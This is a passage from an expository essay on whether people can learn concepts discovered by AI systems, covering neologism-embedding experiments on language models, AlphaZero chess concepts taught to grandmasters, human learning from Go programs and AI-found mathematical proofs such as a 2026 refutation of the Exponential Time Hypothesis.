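1. They added one new word to the model's vocabulary. Its embedding started as a copy of the embedding of a neutral word, such as "accurate".
2. They took 700 questions and had a stronger model write answers that showed some concept, such as flattery. To each question they added a request for an answer of the new kind ("Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap).
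3. They trained the new word's embedding until the request made those answers more likely than the model's usual ones. Every other number in the model stayed frozen.
4. They asked the model what the word meant. Sometimes they asked for synonyms. For longer descriptions they put twelve questions to it, and a second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed its replies into one instruction.
5. They removed the new word from the request, put the synonym or description in its place, and measured whether the model behaved in the same way.

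The design is clever because the model is frozen. The model never saw a definition of the word, and only the word's embedding changed. If the model can describe the word in English, it must be working out the meaning from the embedding's effect on it. Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalization, and they call the last step plug-in evaluation.

They scored each request by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual answers and the training answers:

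gap closed = (score with the request − usual score) / (training score − usual score).

For the single-sentence concept, the model's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers averaged 1.2. Reducing the average to 2 sentences would close 98% of the gap, since (42.9 − 2) / (42.9 − 1.2) ≈ 0.98.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
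| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

On average, the long descriptions worked nearly as well as the trained words. This suggests that even a small model can sometimes turn a pattern it learned from examples into usable English.

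The result for the fourth concept is less encouraging. Although English can describe it simply ("use the word 'like' a lot"), the model's description closed only 32% of the gap. Even that figure may overstate how well the model described the concept, because Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed how often "like" appeared in the replies, rather than relying on what the replies said about the word.

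The score of 127% for wrong answers is also odd, since it means the description produced worse answers than the training examples did. The description was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, and often to answer with one random word or a string of characters. Such answers are wrong, but they differ from confident, well-written wrong answers. Plug-in evaluation measures whether a description has the intended effect, and a description can have that effect without capturing the concept.

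### Synonyms that work only on machines

In an early, informal test, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. One of its suggestions was "lack", which they assumed was a mistake. But when they asked the model for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu was little more than a list of three ingredients and the word "Repeat".

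"Lack" also worked on a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, reducing its median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they have the same effect on a machine as the original word but seem unrelated to it to a human reader. In other examples, asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer made it more flattering, and asking for a "tiny" one made it more likely to be wrong.

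*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, an account of the same research, adds that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone. The new word may mean something closer to "curt" than to "one sentence long", in which case "lack" described it better than the researchers' own label. That would make the result a little less alien, since people can see how an answer that lacks things might be curt, though nobody would guess that meaning from "lack" alone.

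One way to check a model's description of a concept is to give it to another model and see whether it works there too. "Lack" would have passed this check, because it also worked on Gemini. But both models come from Google and may have learned the association from similar data, so it would be better to test the description on an unrelated model, and better still to test it on a person.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the experiment on Mistral 7B with two new words. A word for answers under 50 words closed 95.5% of the gap, and a word for answers suited to young children closed 69.2%. When they asked the model to describe the second word, it sometimes made up other words, such as "poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues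 think these may be garbled versions of the new word.

They also tested the plain English instructions they had used to generate the training answers. These closed 94.8% of the gap for short answers, about as much as the new word did, and 85.7% for child-friendly answers, more than the new word did. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, nobody yet knows when self-verbalization works, so these successes may not carry over to more complicated concepts.

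### What the new words imply for translation length

Each of Park and colleagues' words has a trained embedding of 4,096 numbers. Reading those numbers aloud at one per second would take more than an hour and teach the listener nothing, whereas the English instruction takes a few seconds to read and works about as well as the embedding. A concept can therefore take thousands of numbers to write in a model's own format and still have a short English translation.

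The model's translation may be much longer than necessary. Its condensed description of the wrong-answer word runs to 70 words, but "answer incorrectly" would have been more accurate. Measuring k from the model's own descriptions would therefore give 70 for a concept whose real value is 2. The length of a translation also depends on the reader. For "lack", the model's translation was a single word, but a person would need at least a sentence of explanation to understand it.

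Naming a concept saves words only when people use it repeatedly. If a concept takes 70 words to describe and comes up 100 times, spelling it out each time takes 7,000 words. Defining a one-word name once and then using it 100 times takes 170. The listener still has to learn what the name means, and plug-in evaluation can't show whether people would, because it tests only machines.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers chose most of the concepts. Flattery and brevity already had English names, so they were bound to have short translations. The closest thing to a machine concept in these experiments was a word trained to request answers that a stronger Gemini model would score as more probable than its ordinary answer. No human has that concept in any detail. When Hewitt and colleagues used the new word, 67% of the answers met the standard, compared with 28% when they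 gave the model five examples instead.

So the word conveyed something that five examples didn't. "Write conventionally and avoid surprises" might capture part of it in English, but an exact statement of the probabilities Gemini assigns would be a copy of Gemini. Nobody knows how good a description of a few pages could be.

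## Whether people can learn superhuman concepts, and what words contribute

Researchers have mostly tested machine-written explanations on other machines. Fewer experiments have tested whether people can learn a superhuman concept, and the best-known one used almost no words to teach chess grandmasters.

### AlphaZero's concepts and four grandmasters

The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Schut and colleagues wanted to know whether it had ideas that top players lacked but could learn. They posted their study in 2023, and the journal PNAS published it in 2025.

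They began by looking for concepts inside the program. AlphaZero's neural network describes each chess position with several long lists of numbers, including one with 16,384 entries. The program also searches ahead before it moves, which leaves it with a preferred line of play and some inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that it prefers a line because of some concept, and that the concept corresponds to a direction v in the lists of numbers. They found v by solving

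minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the list for the position t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the list for the same point in an inferior line. The product v · z multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, which gives the position's score for the concept. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the total size of v's entries. Keeping it small pushes most of them to zero, so v ignores whatever it doesn't need.

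Suppose the lists had only three entries. The preferred line leads to the positions (2, 5, 1) and (4, 6, 1), and the inferior line to (3, 2, 1) and (4, 3, 2). The direction (0, 1, 0) separates them, because the positions in the preferred line score 5 and 6 and those in the inferior line score 2 and 3. Whatever the second entry represents may be the reason for AlphaZero's choice.

Most of the directions were no use for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in the relevant positions, trained it on positions that exemplified a concept, and checked whether it did better on others of the same kind. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns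 in 17,184 positions from human games, then from patterns in the same number of positions from AlphaZero's games. They kept a direction only if they could rebuild it better from AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 175 of every 10,000 candidates would survive both filters.

The study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because it tested only concepts that another network had already learned from a small set of examples. The rejected directions presumably include a lot of noise, but they could also include AlphaZero's deepest ideas.

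Four grandmasters took part, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who later won the title. They first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's moves and part of its calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in each test | Extra puzzles solved |
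|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 | 1 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The final puzzles were new, so memorising the first set of solutions wouldn't have been enough to solve them. The improvement is therefore some evidence that these players weren't cognitively closed to all of the concepts.

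The study would be stronger evidence if a control group of grandmasters had studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, with solutions. The players may have improved because the final puzzles were easier, or because they had learned something more general, such as to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues made this comparison only with the student network, which learned more from the concept's examples than from random ones. But the scoring may have hidden some of the players' learning, because in the final test they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, which counted as a failure.

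### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

For one concept, a grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the earlier puzzles, the grandmaster brought White's bishop into play on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first and retreats to e3 only after Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6.

The bishop ends up where the grandmaster wanted it, but Black's pawn has moved to h6, which weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, then goes on developing the other pieces. White has the better position after this sacrifice with the pawn on h6, but would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

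Other puzzles for this concept look quite different. In one, AlphaZero's plan is to push a pawn that helps protect its own king, to gain space and open lines of attack. In a final puzzle that the grandmaster got right, White uses a bishop to tie a black rook to the defence of a pawn before playing on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, with tactical threats mixed in.

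That description is accurate, but it would probably be useless to a grandmaster, since every strong player already tries to do this. The grandmaster seems to have learned when the idea applies and how much is worth giving up for it. Schut and colleagues suspect that this is the main difference between AlphaZero and human experts. People learn rules such as "bring your king to safety" and "don't trade a queen for lesser pieces", which influence the ideas they consider. AlphaZero never learned these rules, so it considers ideas that experts dismiss.

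The concept also seems more like a new connection between familiar ideas than something like angular momentum, which needs new structure. Chess players already knew that a bishop can provoke a weakness, and the unusual part was the planned queen sacrifice that relied on it. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster could explain the bishop move in a sentence, but the study doesn't show whether a sentence alone would have taught them anything.

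Teaching another concept, playing for space despite having less material, went less well. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues think this concept may simply need more examples.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had much longer to learn from a superhuman program. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. Players learn from a young age to play this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, says in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that people now consider the move reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge.

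Silver also describes AlphaGo Zero, a later program that taught itself for 40 days. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some in favour of its own. Professionals now study the new sequences and play them in top competitions.

A large study of game records supports this account. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these became associated with better decisions.

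This is good evidence that human play changed, but it is less clear what the players learned. A professional who memorises an opening sequence from a program will score well without knowing why the sequence works. A program also did the scoring, so copying the style of programs would tend to raise a player's score, although that style does win games. Before-and-after comparisons can't rule out other causes.

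The programs didn't explain their moves in sentences. KataGo, a widely used one, lists candidate moves, the likely continuation after each and an estimate of the winning chances. Players had to work out the reasons themselves, and presumably did so partly by talking to each other. If one person can learn a concept from a machine's examples, they may be able to explain it to others in ordinary words, and the machine's own ability to explain would then matter less.

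### A machine's strategy in a chain of learners

For a concept to spread like this, people have to be able to pass it on after the machine is gone. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,155 people and a puzzle. Players made ten moves through a network of nodes, and each link between nodes was worth between −50 and 400 points. They could see only the links leading from nodes they had already visited.

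The obvious strategy, taking the largest reward on offer each time, earns at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. A player who accepts three losses of 50 points can reach the 400-point links and earn up to 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650. A small neural network found this strategy in about five minutes of training, but none of the 195 people in the first generation did.

Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the groups, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. People in later generations saw the scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. They watched that player solve four networks, copied each solution and then tried each network themselves. They then solved four new networks for the next generation to watch.

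The better strategy survived to the last generation in nine of the 15 groups that began with machines, even though members of that generation could not have watched a machine directly. Only one of the 15 all-human groups discovered it. In the last generation, people in the groups that began with machines still scored an average of 229 points more than people in the all-human groups.

The players also wrote down how they approached the task, but nobody in the next generation saw these notes. In each later generation of the groups that had begun with machines, about 30 to 50% of people wrote that they were accepting losses on purpose. They had learned the idea by watching, without anyone explaining it, and could then put it into words. People usually think of explanation as working in the opposite order, with the words first.

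The result may not extend to harder concepts. "Take small losses early to reach the big rewards" is a short sentence, and the idea is familiar to anyone who has saved money. The players lacked only a reason to try it in this game, and the machines' high scores gave them one. In pilot experiments, strategies that needed long, exact sequences of actions were too hard for people to learn and pass on. A computer simulation by the same researchers also suggested that machines make a lasting difference only when a strategy is hard for people to discover but not too hard to teach. Since no group received a written explanation, the experiment can't show whether one sentence would have preserved the strategy in the six groups that lost it.

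### Measuring what an explanation adds

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie distinguished three levels of machine learning. A weak learner improves with more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong learner makes people measurably better at the task than they would be after studying examples by themselves.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, use a formula for this benefit:

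E_ex(D, H, M(E)) = τ_ex(D, H₂, M(E)) − τ_h(D, H₁, E).

D is the task, H is a population of people and E is a set of worked examples. One group, H₁, studies the examples, and another, H₂, studies M(E), the machine's explanation of what it learned from them. Both groups are then tested on new cases. τ_h is the first group's average score and τ_ex is the second's. If the first group averages 0.60 and the second 0.68, the explanatory effect is 0.08. If the second group averages 0.55, the effect is −0.05, and the explanation was harmful. The effect measures whether people can use the concept, not whether they enjoy the explanation or can recite it.

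Earlier systems met Michie's standard using explanation templates that experts wrote by hand, for example to teach a winning strategy in a simple board game. Ai and colleagues wanted language models to write the explanations instead, so that experts wouldn't have to write new templates for each subject.

Their task was to find the one faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test splits the parts that could still be faulty in half. If eight parts are equally likely to be faulty, a test that separates four from four provides one bit of information, and halving the group three times always finds the fault. A test that separates one part from the other seven provides only about 0.54 bits on average. A program learned this strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models turned the rules into plain English. AI judges rated the texts, then other people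 checked the highly rated ones for errors and chose the final versions.

Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people and analysed the results of 144. All of them practised on examples and received feedback. Of the 144, 62 also read the machine's explanations, 42 also read short explanations by an expert, and 40 only practised. Everyone then chose tests in 15 new problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The same halving strategy helps in all of these problems.

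The explanations made no significant difference in any of the three subjects (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for water pipes and 0.41 for lists). Ai and colleagues then looked at the 56 people who had done best at the start. Those who read the expert's text scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those with no text, and also did better than those who read the machine's text. The machine's text gave no advantage over practice alone. The evidence that the expert's text helped is only suggestive, because it comes from an exploratory analysis with fewer than 20 people per group on average.

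The expert used 38 words to explain how to choose a test, telling the reader to work out the two groups that each test would create and pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The machine's text contains the same rule but takes more than 300 words and introduces four named tools, such as a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator", that the reader has to keep track of. An earlier study in the same line of research found that an explanation does harm when following it is harder than solving the problem without help.

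AI judges didn't detect this problem. They rated explanations like the machine's above the older hand-written templates, even though people had learned from the templates. A high score from an AI judge is therefore poor evidence that people will learn from a text.

The trial is also only weak evidence that explanations don't work. With groups of this size, it could easily have missed an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation. The language models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may write better lessons. Halving the suspects is also not a superhuman concept, since many people work it out as children playing guessing games.

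### Chess advice in plain English

A newer trial had a more encouraging result for explanations in words. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, asked 30 university students to solve chess puzzles with no help, with a solution from a chess book or with a text by OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers had given o3 a chess engine's best moves and the engine's answers to the opponent's main replies, and asked it to describe the strategy in English.

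The researchers scored each attempt by the estimated chance of winning from the final position. In one version, the opponent always played the engine's top move. In a harder version, they tried three replies at each turn and continued with the one the student handled worst.

| Help given | Opponent makes the top move | Hardest of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Text from a chess book | 0.573 | 0.531 |
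| Text by o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| Perfect play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

With o3's text, students closed 56% of the gap to perfect play when the opponent made the expected moves and 27% when it didn't. With the book's text, they closed 45% and 33%. Students who understand the idea behind a solution should be able to adapt it when the opponent plays differently. The larger drop with o3's text suggests that students were using it more like a recipe. They also had the text in front of them while playing the puzzle it explained, so the trial shows that people can follow English advice from a machine but doesn't show that they learned a concept they could use later.

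A concept's name is of little use to a player who can't find the moves that go with it. Cui and colleagues also tested advice that only names a concept, though only on AI players. Telling o3 that a puzzle involved, for instance, a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, changed its score by −0.011. A text based only on such concepts raised the score by 0.026, while one based on actual moves raised it by 0.191. A weaker model gained more from the concept-based text, but partly because o3 had added its own move suggestions to it.

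Putting a chess engine's knowledge into words also loses some of it. S I, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, call this loss "verbalization debt". They trained two versions of a language model to work with a chess engine on tasks such as writing commentary and judging how interesting a puzzle is. One version received the engine's assessment as text. The other received the same text along with some of the engine's internal numbers, converted into a form the model could use, and did better on every task. The advantage remained with a larger language model.

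English may still be able to express what the numbers contained. The text was a standard list of the engine's top moves with their probabilities and values, which is far from the best possible explanation. The version with access to the numbers wrote commentary that people preferred for its insight and depth, so some of what the standard text left out may have ended up in English.

Other models now play board games very well and talk about their moves. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to reason about Go in words and to play about as well as human professionals. The training rewarded good moves and accurate estimates of the winning chances, regardless of whether the reasoning was true or would help a person. The published tests measure the model's play, not what anyone learned from it.

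Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, made explanation the main goal. Their model, QUEEN, connects a language model to a strong chess network. To improve QUEEN, they had it explain the positions that would follow its three most promising moves. Another model combined these explanations into one of the original position, and QUEEN trained on the result. Over seven rounds, its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the grandmaster median of 2730 on the same scale.

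QUEEN is much better at chess than at talking about chess ideas. An AI judge gave it 2.76 out of 5 for its use of concepts such as forks and pins, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model whose chess rating was over 600 points lower. Bhaskar and colleagues think that their method can't teach the model to describe patterns that aren't described in its training data. If they are right, the method wouldn't enable it to explain superhuman concepts, because nobody has described those yet. They report no test of whether people learn from QUEEN's explanations, and the trial by Ai and colleagues suggests that an AI judge's scores are a poor substitute for one.

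### What physics lectures leave out

Human teachers also find that a clear explanation is often not enough. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected test results from 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students. The students had taken a test of basic ideas about force and motion at the start and end of their course. One version asks, for example, whether a truck or a small car exerts the greater force when they collide. (The forces are equal.)

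To compare classes that started at different levels, Hake used the normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that a class achieves:

g = (final average − initial average) / (100% − initial average).

A class that goes from 40% to 54% has gained 14 of a possible 60 points, so g is about 0.23, the average for the 14 traditional courses. Those courses relied mainly on lectures, standard lab exercises and problem-solving exams. The other 48 courses, in which students made predictions, discussed them and got immediate feedback, averaged 0.48, which would take a class from 40% to about 69%.

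The lecturers understood mechanics, spoke the students' language and had every reason to be honest, so an AI would be unlikely to have better conditions for explaining something. Yet their students made less than a quarter of the possible improvement. Most could presumably recite Newton's laws by the end of the course, so they probably lacked practice in using them.

The comparison is imperfect because Hake didn't assign students to courses at random, and teachers with good results were more likely to submit them. Teachers who try new methods may also be more enthusiastic. But the difference is large, and Hake concluded that interactive methods can improve both understanding and problem-solving well beyond what traditional teaching achieves. These methods still use plenty of words, but students do much more of the talking and find out quickly when they are wrong.

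### Models that question the learner

A language model can teach through conversation instead of lecturing. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should actively help people understand how it thinks over many turns of dialogue, which they call agentic interpretability. The model would keep track of what a person knows and where they are confused, and use this to decide what to explain or ask next.

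The proposal borrows an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that people learn most from tasks they can't quite do alone but can manage with guidance. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It questions a chess player and finds that they understand sacrifices but struggle with complex positional play. It then introduces a superhuman concept under a new name, sets puzzles at the right level and answers the player's questions.

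A tutor like this could fix some of the problems in the earlier experiments. The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's preferred line but couldn't try their own moves to see how it would reply. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this as an improvement. The readers in the trial by Ai and colleagues all got the same 300 words. A tutor could have asked each reader to choose a test, seen what went wrong and explained only that.

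So far this is only a proposal. Kim and colleagues expect such tutors to be hard to evaluate, because every conversation is different and the learner's replies affect what the tutor does next. They suggest having language models play the learner where appropriate. The other trials give reason for caution, because when opponents could vary their replies, o3 gained more from texts by o3, while the students gained more from the chess book. If researchers tuned a tutor on simulated learners, it might become very good at teaching language models but less good at teaching people.

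None of these studies tested written explanations of concepts that were new to people. The grandmasters studied new concepts without written explanations, and Ai and colleagues tested written explanations of a familiar concept. A better experiment would give three groups of strong players the same AlphaZero puzzles. One group would see only the solutions, another would also read a short explanation of each concept, and a third would work with a tutor that questioned them. A fourth group would study random AlphaZero positions instead, as the control that the grandmaster study lacked. Comparing the groups' scores on new puzzles would show how much the words helped.

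## How long the gap lasts in mathematics and in other domains

Good teaching helps people learn a concept faster, but how far they lag behind an AI also depends on the subject. According to Manheim's middle position, the rules of chess limit how strange a good move can be, but an AI working in a domain without such limits might keep finding solutions that no person could follow.

The purpose of a domain can also limit the gap. Manheim gives the example of an AI that designs cities. People have to live in these cities and find their way around, so a street plan that nobody could make sense of would be a bad one. This limits how strange the plan can be more than it limits how strange the reasons for it can be, because people can use a metro line without knowing why its stations are where they are.

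Whether a domain has tight rules is a poor guide to how quickly people catch up. Chess has a small board and simple rules, but endgame tablebases contain wins that nobody can explain. In the autumn of 2026, specialists needed only weeks to explain some surprising AI proofs to each other, even though mathematics lets people define almost anything they like.

### What makes a domain easy to catch up in

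Brinkmann and colleagues think that people will adopt a machine's discovery only if they can see that it works, which is much easier in some domains than in others. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying, even if finding the factors took an hour. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, can check a long mathematical argument. A doctor who wants to know whether a treatment slows ageing may have to wait decades, and Manheim suggests that an AI might succeed there through insights that people can't match. Slow checking also slows learning, because learners take longer to find out that they have misunderstood.

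An explanation can be much shorter if the listeners already share a notation and years of training. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes an AI proof of a theorem he had left open in 2016. The proof starts where his paper stopped, so he needed no introduction to the problem, although he still expected to need time to digest the new tricks.

Results also differ in how much people can learn from them. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjectured limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model used existing mathematical tools. Several experts thought a proof of the conjecture would have been much richer, because such proofs usually need new insights that also help with other problems. When an AI succeeds by using a known tool in a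 new place, the conceptual gap is fairly small to begin with.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT puzzle has n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names up to three switches, for example "switch 4 is on or switch 9 is off", and the solver must find a setting that obeys every rule. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ settings. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

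Better methods exist, but in 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that the time needed must grow at least as fast as 2^(δn) for some fixed δ greater than zero. Under this hypothesis, a clever algorithm might lower the constant in the exponent, but no sequence of algorithms could bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

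An OpenAI model found a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October 2026, and Lean confirmed it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. OpenAI announced it on 26 October, after three scientists had spent ten days making the proof easier to read, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. A few hours later, Anthropic announced a refutation its own model had found, also on 16 October. At that point no human had worked through all of the material. Within days, other researchers had posted simpler proofs, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, 2026).

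The main idea of one of OpenAI's algorithms is easy to follow in a small case. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, use three switches and two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. The algorithm finds that number indirectly:

1. It gives each rule a score of 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not, multiplies the two scores, and adds up the products for all eight settings. The total is 5.
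2. Counting would be easier if the rules shared no switches, because the algorithm could count each group of switches separately and multiply. Two groups of 50 switches have 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings to try, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰. Here, though, both rules mention switch 2.
3. So the algorithm adds a dial, T. Wherever the second rule mentions switch 2, it now reads (1 − T) × (switch 2) + T × (switch 3). At T = 0 nothing has changed. At T = 1 the rule mentions only switch 3, and the puzzle splits in two.
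4. At T = 1 the first rule has three good settings of switches 1 and 2, and the second has one good setting of switch 3. The total is 3 × 1 = 3.
5. As the dial turns, the total follows a straight line with a slope of −2. Going back from T = 1 to T = 0 therefore adds 2, which gives 5.

The total at T = 1 is the wrong answer to the original puzzle, but it lies on a line that leads to the right answer.

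In a large puzzle, the line becomes a curve, so the algorithm needs readings at several positions of the dial, along with the slope at each position and how fast the slope changes. It usually can't separate the groups completely either, so it gives each group a few summaries of the others, such as how many of their switches are on. Using smaller groups requires more summaries, and using fewer dial positions requires more information about slopes. Most of the work goes into keeping the group size, the number of summaries, the number of dial positions and the amount of slope information small at the same time.

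OpenAI proved its best bound by another method, which combines tables of numbers along a network. Anthropic's algorithm also works on a network. Each link represents a test of whether two copies of a value agree, and the algorithm rewrites these tests as sums of simpler terms. In the simplest case, the copies s₁ and s₂ are each +1 or −1, and the test is ½(1 + s₁s₂), which equals 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. Each of its two terms factors into a part for s₁ and a part for s₂, which breaks the link between them. Breaking every link one at a time would produce far too many terms, so the algorithm rewrites whole sets of links together, merges parts of the network and repeats the process.

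For puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, both algorithms take time 2^O(n/√log n). Since √log n grows without limit, the exponent eventually falls below δn for every δ, so the hypothesis is false. But the saving grows slowly, doubling only when n has about four times as many digits. Dias and Lima traced the constants in OpenAI's best proof and found that it guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only if the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. Nobody will ever run the algorithm on a puzzle that large, so its value to people is almost entirely in the ideas behind it.

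### What people did with the refutation

People showed within weeks that they could use those ideas. Dias and Lima explained the dial and also proved a limit on one version of the method. The share of switch 2 in the second rule is 1 − T, which starts at 1 and reaches 0 only at T = 1. In general, each link can break at only a few positions of the dial, so few links break at some position. The method therefore takes at least 2^(c√n) time on random puzzles with enough rules, for some constant c. Knowing why a method must fail beyond some point is better evidence of understanding than repeating its proof.

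On 30 October, four days after the announcement, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) improved a bound on how large a puzzle must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older ones. For counting solutions to puzzles with as many rules as switches, the bound fell from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules to about 2⁴²⁰, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Claude models searched for and developed the proofs, ran the calculations and drafted the text, while Majdoddin chose the questions and decided on every statement. The paper is good evidence that a person working with an AI can build on such a proof in days, but weaker evidence about what a person could learn from the proof alone.

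Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) had proved a new theorem by 10 November, in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*. A nondeterministic machine is an imaginary computer that may guess at each step and succeeds if any series of guesses works. An ordinary computer can imitate t of its steps by trying all 2^t series of guesses, but they proved that 2^O(t/√log t) time is enough. The obvious proof fails because the standard way to turn the machine's run into a 3-SAT puzzle uses about t log t switches. Putting that number into the new bound for 3-SAT gives an exponent of about t√log t, which is worse than trying everything. They got around this by cutting the run into short stretches and translating each one separately. Their theorem relies more on what the AI systems had proved than on why it was true, so other people could have used the refutation this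 way before they understood it.

Hundreds or even thousands of published results had assumed that the hypothesis was true. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) showed that many of them still hold, with slightly weaker bounds, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. This hypothesis is roughly that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to n^0.99, or to any other power of n below 1. The AI algorithms don't refute it, because their exponent, n/√log n, is larger than any such power once n is large enough. The field could adapt quickly partly because a suitable concept had been in its literature for 36 years.

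Impagliazzo was less satisfied. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he said he would have much preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thought process. He thinks this process is often worth more than the solution, and that access to the AI model is the closest substitute. A model can at least answer questions about its proof, though its account of how it found the proof may not be accurate.

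The refutation was close to a best case for the hopeful argument. Many specialists already knew the problem well, and three people had improved the text before anyone else saw it. The main ideas also seem to connect familiar tools in new ways rather than introduce concepts that need new structure. For centuries, mathematicians had been reconstructing curves from a few points, and computer scientists had long used polynomials for counting.

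### A proof that was hard to read

On 6 October, less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had released 372 major results at once, according to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026). At the time, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns lists of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. The conjecture says that even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is as hard as solving 3-SAT and other famously difficult problems.

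The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the first night she found the paper so badly written that she thought nobody could read it without an AI's help. Its central construction seemed alien to her. She then spent nearly all her working time on the proof, with Subhash Khot (the conjecture's author), several other specialists and GPT-6 Astra. By 30 October she had given two talks on it and planned to repeat them in a two-hour session, with one hour on background and one on the new construction, a code she describes as "Hadamard with a noise test".

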